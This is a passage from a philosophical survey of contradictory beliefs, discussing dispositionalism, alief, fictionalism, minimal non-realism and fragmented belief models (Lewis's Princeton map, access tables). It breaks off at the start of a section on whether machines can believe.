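This does not prove that Joan has contradictory beliefs. If we say instead that she is 99 per cent sure the bridge is safe but dreads a collapse, we get the same predictions from a description of about the same length. Further observations might favour one description. For example, someone who only dreads a collapse should cross if the detour becomes long enough. But if the two descriptions did equally well however long we watched her, Dennett would say there was no fact about which was correct. So his view allows contradictory beliefs, but implies there may be no fact about whether a particular person has them.

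### Profiles of dispositions

Schwitzgebel calls his version of dispositionalism superficialism because he takes a person's beliefs to depend entirely on facts near the surface, including her thoughts and feelings. To believe that plaid dungarees are hideous, for example, is to be disposed to say so if asked, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted at the sight of them, and to think less of a friend's taste when he buys a pair. These dispositions hold only if nothing interferes. A tactful woman who believes this will say nothing to a friend who is proud of his new dungarees, and she might even wear a pair to put off a suitor.

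He compares beliefs to personality traits. Something in an extravert's brain makes her outgoing, but being an extravert consists in being outgoing. A creature with a completely different brain could be just as extraverted. Similarly, whatever gives someone the dispositions typical of a belief is not part of the belief.

To defend this, he imagines two friends, Trina and Jordan, who share every disposition concerning plaid dungarees, although Jordan's mind works quite differently inside. A philosopher might insist that only Trina believes they are hideous, and that Jordan "schmelieves" it. We would then want a third word for what the two have in common, and that is the word we would use every day. We usually want to know things like which birthday present a friend would like, and her inner workings matter to us only as far as they affect that. The argument makes a good case for having a word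 that describes dispositions alone. A representationalist could reply that everyday usefulness does not decide what psychologists should study. For example, biologists had good reasons to stop counting whales as fish, even though people had found it convenient.

Schwitzgebel thinks that many people partly have a belief, much as someone can partly have a personality trait. A man who is lively at work and silent at parties is neither simply an extravert nor simply an introvert. Schwitzgebel's best-known example, from "Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs", is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence. She sincerely says that the races are equally intelligent, and she argues for it well. But when she looks around the room on the first day of class, the black students never seem to her among the brightest. A clever remark surprises her more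 from a black student than from a white one. When she helps to hire staff, a black applicant has to do more to impress her. She may know all this about herself and try to correct for it.

Schwitzgebel concludes that Juliet is in between believing and not believing that the races are equally intelligent. To see why he does not ascribe both this belief and its opposite to her, suppose there are 20 situations in which someone who believes in equality and someone who believes the opposite would react in opposite ways. If Juliet reacts like the first person in 12 of them, she reacts like the second in the other eight. She could not react like the first in 18 and also like the second in 18. So if having a belief requires closely matching its typical profile, nobody can fully have both. But if sincere, well-reasoned assent were instead enough for one belief, and habitual expectations were enough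 for the other, Juliet could have both without closely matching either profile.

The label "in-between" also covers people who have little in common. Juliet and a man who has never made up his mind about race and intelligence are both in between, but he hesitates when he speaks and reacts, and she does not. Describing each person's dispositions in detail, as Schwitzgebel advises, would distinguish them. But when we do this for Juliet, we find two fairly stable and opposed sets of reactions, which is what people who ascribe contradictory beliefs to her had in mind.

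### Aliefs

Another way to avoid ascribing contradictory beliefs is to say that one of the two conflicting states is not a belief. In 2008 the philosopher Tamar Gendler introduced the word "alief" for a state that combines an impression of something, a feeling about it and an urge to act. In one of her examples, a visitor trembles as she steps onto the Skywalk, a glass platform that juts out over the Grand Canyon, even though she knows it is safe. According to Gendler, the visitor believes that she is safe, but the view triggers an alief that combines the impression of a long drop, fear and an urge to step back. On this account, a belief changes as soon as our overall evidence changes, but the alief persists however much the visitor knows about the strength of the glass.

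Experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues support the distinction. They had people label one bottle of sugar as sugar and another as cyanide. Many were then reluctant to drink from the second bottle, although they had put the label on it themselves. In a later study, people were reluctant even when the label said that the bottle did not contain cyanide. Believing that a bottle contains cyanide is the opposite of believing that it doesn't, but the word "cyanide" seems to put people off either way. If a state is insensitive to the word "not", it is hard to see how it could be a belief that contradicts another.

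Gendler would say that Juliet believes in equality but has aliefs that conflict with that belief. This is less convincing than Gendler's account of the visitor. Juliet's surprise at a clever remark suggests that she expected something else, and expectations can respond to evidence. If her surprise faded over ten years of teaching brilliant black students, it would have responded to evidence much as a belief does, only more slowly.

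Albahari (2013) argues in *Alief or belief?* that we should not expect one diagnosis to fit every such case. She compares two visitors to the Skywalk who both judge that it is safe and would bet on it. One hesitates briefly, then walks onto the glass, while the other has a phobia of heights and refuses to set foot on it. What we say about the second visitor depends on what we think belief requires.

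| What belief requires | What the phobic visitor believes |
|---|---|
| Sincere judgment | only that the platform is safe |
| Matching conduct and feelings | only that it is not safe |
| Both of these | neither (she is in between) |
| Either of these | both that it is safe and that it is not |

Albahari accepts the last criterion, on which either sincere judgment or the right kind of conduct is enough for belief. She decides which conduct is of the right kind by asking what beliefs and aliefs are for. The biological function of belief, in her view, is to keep an accurate record of the world, which guides action when combined with a desire. Aliefs make us react faster by preparing us to act. The phobic visitor acts as anyone would who wanted to live and thought the glass would break, so Albahari ascribes to her both the belief that it is safe and the belief that it is not. The other visitor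 also wants to live but walks out onto the glass, so he has only the belief that it is safe, plus an alief that makes him hesitate.

Treating the two visitors differently is sensible, but the phobic visitor may not have contradictory beliefs. She might refuse because she expects to be terrified, which is a good reason to stay off the platform even if she is certain that it will hold. We could find out more by watching what she does when her children want to go. If she waves them on, she probably does not believe that the glass will break. If she grabs them by the arm while still assuring everyone that it is safe, Albahari's diagnosis looks much more plausible.

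### Beliefs as a useful fiction

The philosopher Adam Toon defends a form of fictionalism in *Mind as Metaphor* (2023). According to Toon, we talk about beliefs as if they were like the notes, lists and maps that guide what we do. When we say that Tom believes there is a meeting on Tuesday, we speak as if he had a note about it in his head. There need not be any such note, but we use the metaphor to convey something about how Tom will behave. Similarly, someone who says that a town is in the heel of Italy uses the picture of a boot to convey where the town is.

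Fictionalists can easily accommodate contradictory beliefs. A man can have two notes in his pocket that contradict each other, so we can pretend that Tom has two such notes in his head. The story we tell about him is consistent, although it describes notes that conflict. The Sherlock Holmes stories, by contrast, are themselves inconsistent, because Dr Watson's war wound is sometimes in his shoulder and sometimes in his leg. For a fictionalist, the only remaining question is whether this pretence helps us understand what Tom does about lunch.

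Wright's objection to instrumentalists, that taking a useful stance toward somebody already involves having attitudes, seems to apply to Toon's account too. If I speak of Tom as if he had a note in his head, I must be pretending, or at least using a metaphor and expecting my listeners to understand it. These attitudes cannot all be part of the fiction. Toon could say that using a metaphor is a public practice that we can describe without mentioning anyone's attitudes. But it is difficult to describe that practice without saying that speakers mean or understand anything.

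### Beliefs that exist but are not natural

Krzysztof Posłajko takes a milder position, which he calls minimal non-realism, in his book *Unreal Beliefs* (2024). He says that beliefs exist and that people often speak the truth when they ascribe them, but that beliefs are not real in the way atoms are. By "real" he means what Lewis called natural. A natural property makes the things that have it objectively similar, appears in causal explanations, and is suitably related to the fundamental properties of physics. Posłajko thinks the property of believing a given proposition meets none of these conditions.

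Posłajko, in *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, compares believers to heads of state. Many people really are heads of state, and it can be important to know who they are, for example when seating guests at a banquet. But some are figureheads and others are dictators, so we can't expect to discover much that is true of all of them beyond what the title implies. Biologists have found that predators, by contrast, share many features besides the hunting that makes them predators. Posłajko sees no good evidence that everyone who believes the same thing has so much in common. In an example he borrows from Wright, someone who believes that the sea is cold may refuse to bathe, or she may plunge in happily because she likes cold water.

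In 2026 the journal *Studia Semiotyczne* (39(1)) published a set of replies to the book, with an answer from Posłajko. One of them contains the full version of Kozak's argument that beliefs must be real causes. Take a student who believes that 3 is greater than 2 and that 2 is greater than 1, but also that 3 is less than 1. Her teacher explains the mistake, and she gives up the last belief. The argument runs roughly as follows:

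1. Norms of reasoning sometimes change what people think. The student drops a belief because she sees that it conflicts with the others.
2. A norm can change what she thinks only if she accepts it and applies it to other things that she accepts. To accept something in this sense is to believe it.
3. Unless something supernatural happens between her earlier beliefs and her later ones, the earlier ones help to cause the change. So beliefs are causes.
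4. To follow the same norm today and tomorrow, she must have a belief with the same content on both days. So beliefs are stable enough for us to tell them apart.
5. Whatever is a cause and can be told apart from other things in this way is real in Posłajko's sense.

If Kozak is right, the reality of belief is easiest to see when a person's beliefs conflict, because only then can a norm of consistency correct that person.

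Posłajko replies by rejecting the first step. A norm can apply to people without guiding them. We judge one another's English by the rules of grammar, although few of us decided to follow them. He suggests that we likewise pick up habits of reasoning unconsciously, that other people criticise them, and that further unconscious processes then improve them. He admits that denying that people can deliberately adopt a norm of reasoning may be a serious drawback.

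This may be how children learn to reason, but it does not fit a student who says "Oh, I see, that can't be right" and crosses out her answer. Posłajko could have objected to the third step instead. Something in the student's mind causes her to cross out the answer, but it does not follow that there is a separate cause for each belief we ascribe to her. Kozak himself says his argument does not favour inner sentences over dispositions.

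Curry, in *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)*, defends the reality of beliefs by looking at the people who ascribe them. Arsenic and snake venom have little in common chemically, but both are poisons because of what they do to living things, and poison is clearly real. Curry thinks beliefs are likewise real because of what they do for us when we deal with one another. For example, Alicja thinks that her friends Jan and Lena believe Poland will qualify for the World Cup, and she bets on how they will bet. She is likely to win if she is right about what they believe and to lose if she is wrong. Ascribing the belief does not by itself explain her success, so something about Jan and Lena must make the ascription true.

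Posłajko answers that an ascription can be true without picking out a natural kind, as "she is a head of state" can. He also doubts that we can learn much from such ascriptions, because people with the same belief may do many different things. But we cannot predict much from the word "poison" either until we know the dose and who has swallowed it. Once Alicja knows that Jan and Lena like to gamble and want to win, knowing what they believe about Poland helps her a great deal in predicting what they will do.

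Mölder (2026), in *Belief: Minimal Non-Realism and the Constitutive Role of Interpretation*, agrees with Posłajko that beliefs are not a natural kind, but thinks that having a belief depends on interpretation. On his account, a person has the beliefs that a competent interpreter could ascribe to her after fitting together the evidence about her behaviour, surroundings, background and other mental states, provided that the ascription would not need revising. He contrasts beliefs with boulders, which geologists define as rocks more than 25.6 centimetres across. We can tell whether a rock is a boulder just by measuring it, but no such measurement can tell us what someone believes. Posłajko asks whether this means only that beliefs are harder to detect than boulders. If so, he points out, nearly everyone who holds an intermediate view can agree. Mölder answers that interpretation helps to determine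 which description is correct. His view really differs from dispositionalism only if people's dispositions can leave open what they believe.

### Whether minimal non-realism is stable

Posłajko avoids Wright's regress because he grants that attitudes exist and that people truly ascribe them. He still calls his view a form of anti-realism, partly because he thinks ordinary people are mistaken about beliefs. We judge what someone believes from what she says and does, but we then assume that an inner state causes her behaviour. Posłajko thinks we should give up this assumption but keep the word "belief".

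Mölder objects that this makes Posłajko's view change whenever our concept of belief does. As long as the concept includes the mistake, nothing quite fits it, and Posłajko is close to saying that there are no beliefs. If we correct the concept, it will fit the facts perfectly, and Posłajko will have become a realist by his own standard.

It is also unclear whether ordinary people make the mistake. Komorowska-Mach, in *Rethinking Folk Realism About Beliefs*, compares talk of beliefs to talk of the weather. We say that branches break because it is windy without supposing that an object called windiness breaks them. She adds that we readily speak of someone's contradictory beliefs but never ask how many beliefs he has about a subject. We might be expected to ask if we thought of beliefs as separate objects in the head. Posłajko accepts much of this but still thinks we picture beliefs as states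 that we store and activate when needed. He argues that the simplest reading of "because" in "she left because she believed it was late" is the causal one. This is weak evidence, since, as Schwitzgebel observes, we also say that a glass broke because it was fragile, and fragility is a disposition.

Wright's suspicion that no form of anti-realism about the mind is stable therefore has some support. Fictionalists seem to rely on attitudes that they treat as fictional. Posłajko does not, but his remaining anti-realism is mainly the claim that those who share a belief have little else in common, which many realists about ordinary things could accept.

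His view allows contradictory beliefs, as his comparison with heads of state suggests. Most countries have one head of state, but Andorra has two, the president of France and the Bishop of Urgell. Nothing in nature prevents or requires this, since it depends on the rules for applying the title and on the facts about Andorra. On Posłajko's view, whether Joan can have two opposite beliefs similarly depends on our rules for ascribing beliefs and on what she says and does. If the rules let us ascribe one belief because of her words and the other because of her detours, it is true that she has both, but this doesn't mean we have discovered two conflicting causes in her mind.

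### The parishioner, the deacon and the priest

Curry goes further and suggests that the rules can differ from one person to the next. The deacon and the priest in his example have different ideas of what a believer is like, so they disagree about the churchgoer who is not sure about Easter. The deacon thinks faithful Catholics accept what their pastors teach them. The priest thinks a believer can have ten thousand difficulties without doubting, and that the best sign of belief is taking a thoughtful part in the life of the church. In counseling her, the deacon would want to bring her to believe, while the priest would want to strengthen a belief he thinks she already has.

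The deacon goes beyond what she said, because someone can be unsure that Jesus rose from the dead without believing that he stayed dead. If her remark is the only evidence against the priest's view, it supports at most the claim that she lacks the belief that Jesus rose. The two men then disagree about whether she has that one belief. They credit her with opposite beliefs only if the deacon is right to treat doubts like hers as disbelief.

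Suppose that by his own standards he is. If both men are then correct, as Curry suggests, their claims are compatible, just as a man can be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player. The parishioner still does not contradict herself, because we cannot combine a belief from each man's account, any more than we can conclude that the jockey is both tall and short by a single standard.

But a bishop might think, like Albahari, that either sincere words or settled conduct can be enough for belief. If he also agreed with the deacon that her words express disbelief, he would ascribe both beliefs to her. If Curry is right that what she believes depends on the interpreter's model, then she has contradictory beliefs relative to the bishop but not to the priest or the deacon. On this view, we have to say whose standard we mean when we ask whether she contradicts herself, as we do when we ask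 whether the jockey is tall.

Most philosophers would resist this conclusion. As Curry notes, those who take beliefs to be states with a certain role in the believer's mind will say that there is one fact about what she believes, whoever is asking. It might be that she is 55 per cent confident of the resurrection, or that she has one body of belief that includes it and another that excludes it. Schwitzgebel would probably say that she is in between believing it and not believing it. The priest and the deacon could try to settle the matter by seeing whose counsel works. But if she listened to the priest for a few months and stopped asking about Easter, he would say that he had strengthened her belief, and the deacon would say that the priest had finally given her one.

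## Dividing one believer's beliefs into fragments

David Lewis, who taught at Princeton, once believed that the railway tracks there ran roughly north–south, that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, and that the street and the tracks were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees. If he was right about the compass directions, the street and the tracks were at least 50 degrees apart, so his three beliefs could not all be true. In a 1982 paper he explained that his beliefs were fragmented and appeared "now as one consistent corpus, now as another".

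A fragment is a part of an agent's belief state that is internally consistent and guides behaviour only in some circumstances. Davidson also divided the mind, but to explain people like Carlos, who avoids the painful thought that he will fail his driving test. Lewis had no such motive for keeping his beliefs about Princeton separate.

### Why one map is not enough

Egan, in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, fills in how Lewis might have behaved:

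- On Nassau Street, he points across the street when someone asks him which way is north.
- On the train, he points along the tracks.
- In both places he says that the street and the tracks are parallel, and he sets off at right angles to get from one to the other.

Many philosophers represent everything a person believes by a single set of possible worlds, which contains every way things might be that she has not ruled out. She believes whatever is true in all of those worlds. No such set fits Lewis, because there is no possible world in which his three beliefs are all true. If we leave out the belief that the tracks run north–south, we can't explain why he points along them. If we leave out either of the other two, some other part of his behaviour goes unexplained.

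A single set of credences doesn't explain Lewis's behavior any better. At most two of the three propositions can be true together, so coherent credences in them add up to at most 2. If Lewis is equally confident of each, his credence in each is at most two-thirds, and someone that unsure would ask for directions. Supposing that he changes his mind between the station and the street doesn't help either, because he learns nothing on the way that would give him a reason to.

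Egan argues that it does not help to keep a single belief state and allow it to be inconsistent, for instance by adding impossible worlds in which Princeton has an impossible layout. It is hard to say how a person would act if she thought the town was laid out impossibly, but she might choose directions at random or read up on strange geometries. Lewis instead acts like someone with one sensible picture of Princeton when he is on the train, and like someone with a different sensible picture when he is on Nassau Street. If an inconsistent state guided everything he did, we could not use it to predict which way he will point.

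A follower of Fodor could object that a belief box containing all three sentences explains Lewis, if he retrieves different sentences in different places. But this adds a rule about what he retrieves where, which the single state lacked. Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, see no important difference between having two stores of beliefs and having one store with only half accessible at a time.

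### A function from circumstances to belief states

We can build a model of Lewis with two sets of worlds. Let T contain the worlds in which the street and the tracks both run north–south, and let S contain the worlds in which they both run east–west. A function f then assigns one of these sets to each circumstance:

1. f(on the train) = T, and f(on Nassau Street) = S.
2. In circumstance c, Lewis believes whatever is true in every world in f(c).
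3. In circumstance c, he does what would get him what he wants if the real world were in f(c).

Suppose he wants to point north. In every world in T, north lies along the tracks, so on the train he points along them. In every world in S, north lies across the street, so on Nassau Street he points across it. The street and the tracks are parallel in every world in both sets, so the two directions he points in are at right angles to each other.

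The function is as important as the sets. Egan imagines someone who has the same two sets as Lewis but uses S on the train and T on Nassau Street. This person would point across the tracks and along the street, although he has the same information as Lewis. Frank Ramsey called belief a map by which we steer. Seth Yalcin has suggested an atlas instead, and on this picture we need to know when a person uses each page.

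The model also ascribes beliefs that Lewis did not mention. The tracks run east–west in every world in S, so on Nassau Street he believes that they run east–west, which contradicts what he believes on the train. We could test this by asking him there which way the tracks run. If he immediately said "north–south", we would have to revise the model.

The fragment that guides a person can depend on what they are doing as well as where they are. In an example that Egan adapts from Robert Stalnaker, Ron plays excellent chess while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their own games. He does both at the same time and in the same room, so the function cannot depend on place alone.

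It may also have to take account of what someone asks. Egan's Lucille has seen *The Sound of Music*. If we ask her what the youngest von Trapp child was called, she hesitates and says that she doesn't know. If we ask whether the child was called Gretl, she says, "Yes, of course." A single set of credences would have to spread her confidence over several names, perhaps 0.2 on each of five, to explain her first answer, but put nearly all of it on "Gretl" to explain her second. The question itself doesn't seem to persuade her, because then she should also say yes if we ask whether the child was called Liesl.

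In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) argue that to account for what people do, we must specify both the information they have and the conditions under which they can access it. Elga and Rayo specify these conditions with an "access table", which pairs each purpose or question with the information available for it. In one of their examples, which Johnston recounts, Jack can say who Beatrice Ogden is but not who lives in her apartment.

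| Person | Task or question | Information available |
|---|---|---|
| Ron | choosing a move | sound chess strategy |
| Ron | giving advice | mistaken chess strategy |
| Lucille | "What was the youngest child called?" | nothing about her name |
| Lucille | "Was she called Gretl?" | that she was called Gretl |
| Jack | "Who is Beatrice Ogden?" | that she lives in apartment 2h |
| Jack | "Who lives in apartment 2h?" | nothing about who lives there |

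Of these three, only Ron might have contradictory beliefs. Lucille and Jack each have a piece of information that they cannot always use, but neither believes anything that conflicts with it.

A full model must also specify which fragments change when new evidence arrives. A friend of Egan's was watching a film when a storm cut off the power. He went upstairs to check his email and felt foolish when his computer would not turn on. He knew that the power was out and that the computer needed power, but he did not connect the two. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* attributes to Stalnaker the view that people fail to see what follows from their beliefs partly because they do not connect them. If every new piece of evidence updated every fragment, the friend would not have gone upstairs, and his fragments would have become more alike over the years.

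### Fragments as separate stores in memory

Nothing in the model so far implies that Lewis's brain keeps two maps of Princeton. Bendaña and Mandelbaum, who are representationalists, think that people's minds really do contain separate stores of beliefs. Their target is the idea, often associated with Quine, that beliefs form a single web in which a change anywhere can affect everything else. On their theory:

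- People usually open a new store when they enter a new place, and they label it with that place. If you learn the word "pusillanimous" in a café, you will remember it more easily when something reminds you of the café.
- A belief can have copies in several stores, and changing one copy leaves the others as they were.
- Two contradictory beliefs in the same store set off a process that removes the conflict, but two in different stores can remain there indefinitely.
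- If two stores that conflict become active together, they merge, and the person deletes the weaker belief or moves it elsewhere.

Some of Bendaña and Mandelbaum's evidence comes from conditioning. A dog that has learned in one room that a bell means food will salivate when it hears the bell. If the bell then rings repeatedly in another room and no food comes, the dog stops salivating there, but it starts again when it hears the bell in the first room. Psychologists have observed such recoveries after as many as 160 trials without the reward, and in people as well as animals. Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that the later training never changed the store of information formed in the first room. But the dog may have learned that the bell means food in one room and not in the other, and those two beliefs are consistent.

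An experiment on memory gives better evidence that people file information by place. Participants learned a list of 20 everyday objects and later learned a second list. Before learning the second list, some of them went back to the original room and talked about the first. When these participants tried to recall the first list, they wrongly included many objects from the second, but they did not add objects from the first list when recalling the second. The others, who learned the second list elsewhere and without a reminder, made fewer mistakes, about equally in both directions. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think the reminder reopened the store that held the first list, so the new objects went into it. If people kept all their information in a single web, there would be no reason to expect errors in only one direction.

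Bendaña and Mandelbaum also appeal to a study by the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler, who asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. Some had to guess again immediately, and others three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, especially after the delay. Averaging helps when the errors differ. If the right answer is 32, guesses of 20 and 50 are off by 12 and 18, but their average, 35, is off by only 3. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think that the two guesses draw on different stores of information. But the guesses might also come from one large store that people search a little differently each time, so the study shows that people don't use everything they know at once, but not that their knowledge is divided into separate stores.

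To explain contradictory beliefs, Bendaña and Mandelbaum return to the reports of a warehouse fire. Ninety per cent of the readers who saw the correction still mentioned the paint or gas in their answers, and over 90 per cent could recall the correction, so at least 80 per cent did both. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that readers put the original report in a store about the causes of the fire and the correction in a different store. This fits the results, but so does the possibility that readers kept mentioning the paint or gas because they needed some explanation of the fire.

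In a Swedish experiment, people filled in a survey on moral questions, and the experimenters secretly reversed some of the statements participants had agreed with, for instance by changing "permissible" to "forbidden". Many participants did not notice and defended the opposite of what they had said. Bendaña and Mandelbaum say that these people held both views. That seems to go beyond the evidence, since the participants may have been inventing reasons for whatever was on the page. A better test would be whether each view also guides them when nobody shows them an answer.

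Bendaña and Mandelbaum do not claim to have proved their theory, and they suspect that the truth lies somewhere between separate stores and a single web.

### Summaries of behaviour

By their account, Lewis, Stalnaker, Egan, and Elga and Rayo leave open how people store beliefs and can treat fragments as a modeling convenience. An instrumentalist can therefore use the same function f that a realist uses. For her, "Lewis has two maps" summarizes what he will do on the train and on Nassau Street. An interpretationist realist can say that the function belongs to the best interpretation of Lewis, and so is true of him whether or not anyone works it out. Only someone like Mandelbaum has to find the maps in Lewis's memory.

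The difference matters for predictions. Suppose Lewis has two separate stores of beliefs, one he uses on the train and one he uses on Nassau Street, and each contains a copy of "the street and the tracks are parallel". A passenger on the train then shows him a plan of Princeton on which the street and the tracks meet at right angles. If nothing activates the Nassau Street store, the plan should change only the copy he uses on the train, and back on Nassau Street he should still set off at right angles to the street to find the tracks. If the passenger first gets him talking about Nassau Street, the correction should reach both copies. A summary of his past behaviour does not imply either result, although an instrumentalist could update her summary afterwards to include whatever he did.

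Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, thinks fragmentation therefore favours representationalism over dispositionalism. Fragmentation does so only if experiments confirm predictions of this kind, because a dispositionalist can easily describe a man who is disposed to point one way on the train and another on the street, just as sugar is disposed to dissolve in water but not in oil.

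### A fragment for every mistake

The model fits Lewis easily, but that is also a reason to distrust it. If we may add a fragment whenever someone's behaviour surprises us, we can fit any behaviour. We could say, for instance, that the boy at the lemonade stand has a fragment in which 25 − 12 = 11 and that it guided him for three seconds. Elga and Rayo themselves warn that an access table with very finely divided conditions would only list what a person is disposed to do.

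Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, argues that the theory is trivial even with few fragments. The theory implies that if Lewis believes p, he will act as if p is true whenever the fragment containing p is active. But Norby can find no meaning for "active" except that the fragment guides what Lewis does. The theory therefore implies only that when Lewis is disposed to act as if p is true, he is disposed to act as if p is true. We could avoid this by discovering what makes him use one belief or another, such as being on a train. Norby replies that we could then predict what Lewis does from these discoveries alone, and the fragments would add nothing.

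However, fragments may add something by grouping beliefs. If Lewis points along the tracks to indicate north, we can predict that he will also expect the sun to set to one side of the train and will say that Nassau Street runs north–south, without studying separately what prompts each answer. Whether beliefs really come in such groups is a question for psychologists, and Norby thinks the evidence suggests they don't. Memories respond to individual cues, so a picture of an octopus may remind a woman that octopuses have eight legs without reminding her that she thinks every creature with eight legs is an arachnid, although the same memory system handles both. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers models with fragments promising for problems of access, but calls separate fragments "a crude simplification".

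Egan mentions two ways to limit the number of fragments. Bendaña and Mandelbaum require that fragments correspond to how the person actually stores information. Interpretationists can instead require that each fragment improve the overall interpretation of the person. Dennett's test for real patterns shows how this might work. Suppose we ask Lewis 100 questions, half on the train and half on Nassau Street. Each answer implies either that the street and tracks run north–south or that they run east–west. He makes two slips.

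| Model of Lewis | Answers it gets wrong | Bits needed to complete the record |
|---|---|---|
| one map | about 50 | 100 |
| two maps, with a rule for when he uses each | 2 | about 14, plus the rule |
| a choice of map for every answer | 0 | 100, to say which map he used each time |

Two maps pass the test because they shorten the record. A third map that he used only for his two mistakes would probably add more to the record than it removed, so we should call those mistakes slips. The lemonade boy's three-second fragment fails for the same reason. If he gave 11 cents to every customer at the stand but subtracted correctly at school, we would have some reason to add the fragment.

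Norby also objects that a belief that guides someone only sometimes looks too much like mere acceptance. If you tell me that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat, I may talk as though his tooth is gold to keep the conversation going, even though I know it isn't. On the fragmented model, I then seem to believe that it is gold, because I act as if it is in that conversation. But my knowledge is available throughout, and if you asked me to describe the man to the police, I would say his tooth wasn't gold. On the train, by contrast, Lewis would bet his dinner that the tracks run north–south.

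### One person and her overall beliefs

If Lewis has two bodies of belief, we may wonder why he counts as one believer. Two passengers who disagree about which way is north also have two consistent maps between them, and nobody says that either passenger holds contradictory beliefs. Egan raises the possibility of one agent controlling a body by day and another by night, and admits that it is hard to say exactly what distinguishes such a case from a single agent with fragmented beliefs.

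Several things make Lewis a single believer. His fragments share nearly all his beliefs about trains, streets and the rest of the world, and they serve the same desires. What he learns while using one is usually available when he uses the other. Most importantly, if both maps came to mind together, he would treat the conflict as his own mistake and try to correct it, whereas two passengers who disagreed could leave the conflict unresolved. These are matters of degree, so some cases could have no definite answer, but Lewis's is not one of them.

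Dividing a believer's beliefs into fragments doesn't settle what he believes overall. We could say that he believes whatever is in at least one fragment, or only what is in all of them.

| Proposition | On the train | On Nassau Street | In at least one fragment | In every fragment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tracks run north–south | yes | no | yes | no |
| The tracks do not run north–south | no | yes | yes | no |
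| The street and the tracks are parallel | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The tracks do and do not run north–south | no | no | no | no |

If a belief needs to be in only one fragment, Lewis has contradictory beliefs but does not believe a contradiction, because agglomeration holds within each fragment but not across fragments. If a belief must be in every fragment, he never has contradictory beliefs, because every fragment is consistent. But then he has no view about which way the tracks run, even though he can answer immediately when asked. On this view, Lucille also does not believe that the child was called Gretl.

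Neither rule is right for every purpose. Someone who wants to know whether Lucille has ever learned the name should count information in any of her fragments, while someone choosing a guide to Princeton should want one who has the right directions in every fragment. Elga and Rayo would rather give the whole table than a single answer. Schwitzgebel similarly recommends describing an in-between believer's dispositions in detail, though the table also shows that she may be entirely consistent each time she acts.

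### Whether a fragmented believer is irrational

*Seeing and believing*, an earlier paper by Egan, questions whether a perfectly rational person would have only one fragment. People have some unreliable ways of forming beliefs that they cannot turn off at will. If every belief influenced the whole mind, one bad belief could corrupt many good ones, so it may be better to confine it to one fragment. Suppose the evidence supports p. Someone who believes not-p in every circumstance is worse off than someone who believes not-p in some circumstances and suspends judgment in others, even though only the first is unified.

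Fragmentation can also save effort. A driver in Baltimore does not need what she knows about the streets of New Brunswick. She would have good reason to complain only if her knowledge of New Brunswick came to mind in Baltimore and her knowledge of Baltimore came to mind in New Brunswick.

In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Rayo and Elga give each fragment its own credences and treat the choice of what to think about next like any other decision. For example, if Lewis has a one in ten chance of losing 30 minutes by walking the wrong way, his expected loss is three minutes. He should correct his mental map if that would take a minute's thought, but not if it would take an hour and he will never visit Princeton again. Rayo and Elga conclude that rationality often requires people to make their beliefs more unified, but never requires them to see everything that follows from what they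 believe.

Lai defends fragmented believers by arguing that the demand for consistency does not apply to them, because it assumes that a single system of beliefs guides everything a person does. In his view, the author in the preface paradox has no such system. Lai thinks that if she had one, and could vividly recall every claim in her book and her reasons for it, it would be absurd for her to write that the book contains an error. He compares this to adding such a preface to a book with just two claims.

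This comparison is misleading, because a long book is much more likely to contain an error than a book with two claims. Even an author with a perfect memory would have good reason to write the preface, because remembering her reasons for each claim would not make them conclusive. Littlejohn (2024), in *Are There Counterexamples to the Consistency Principle?*, agrees with Makinson that a person can rationally believe a set of propositions that she knows to be inconsistent. If they are right, the author can be rational without her beliefs being divided into fragments. Fragments are more useful for explaining Lewis's case, because he had not noticed any inconsistency.

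*Fragmented Justification* (Pillin, 2026) applies the idea to reasons for belief. Pillin argues that the same evidence can justify a proposition relative to one fragment but not another, because a person's accessible information, focus and practical goals may differ between fragments. She uses this to defend the writer in the preface paradox, and also a climate scientist who seems justified in holding each of several beliefs that cannot all be true.

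Tom's case shows the appeal of this view and its danger. His diary entry seems to justify his belief that the meeting is on Tuesday when he is looking at it and has forgotten his colleague's remark, but not when he is talking to his colleague. But if forgetting were enough, a careless person could justify almost anything by keeping awkward facts out of mind. Pillin therefore proposes precautionary norms about when and how people may fragment their beliefs, and discusses how they should recombine them when practical needs require it. Tom might then be justified in each belief as he uses it and still be at fault for not correcting his diary when his colleague spoke to him.

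All these defences assume that people use one fragment at a time. Johnston thinks they sometimes use two at once, and are right to. She discusses a smoker who has resolved to stop for the fourth time. The smoker's past failures are evidence that she will smoke again, but she can hardly plan to stop unless she believes that she won't smoke again. The resolution seems pointless if she considers only her record, but if she considers only the resolution, she may be overconfident and take no precautions. She needs to consider both when she decides whether to promise her family that she has stopped and whether to give away her cigarettes.

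Johnston is right that the smoker should remember both her record and her resolution, but it is less clear that this requires contradictory beliefs. She could intend to stop, believe that she can, and be 60 per cent confident that she will if she gives her cigarettes away and 20 per cent confident if she keeps them. These attitudes are consistent, and they give her a good reason to get rid of the cigarettes. A fragmentationist needs to attribute contradictory beliefs to her only if she sincerely tells her family that she will never smoke again and then, on her way home, buys a packet for the weekend.

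## Whether a machine can believe, and which part of it would

Dennett's intentional stance allows us to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat, and some philosophers have tried to amend it to prevent this. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, saw no need to. His thermostat turns the heating on when the room is a degree colder than the set temperature and off when it is a degree warmer. He ascribes to it the goal that the room should be OK and, at any moment, the belief that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. He doesn't ascribe beliefs to it about other subjects, such as who won the battle of Waterloo, or about its own beliefs.

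### McCarthy's conditions

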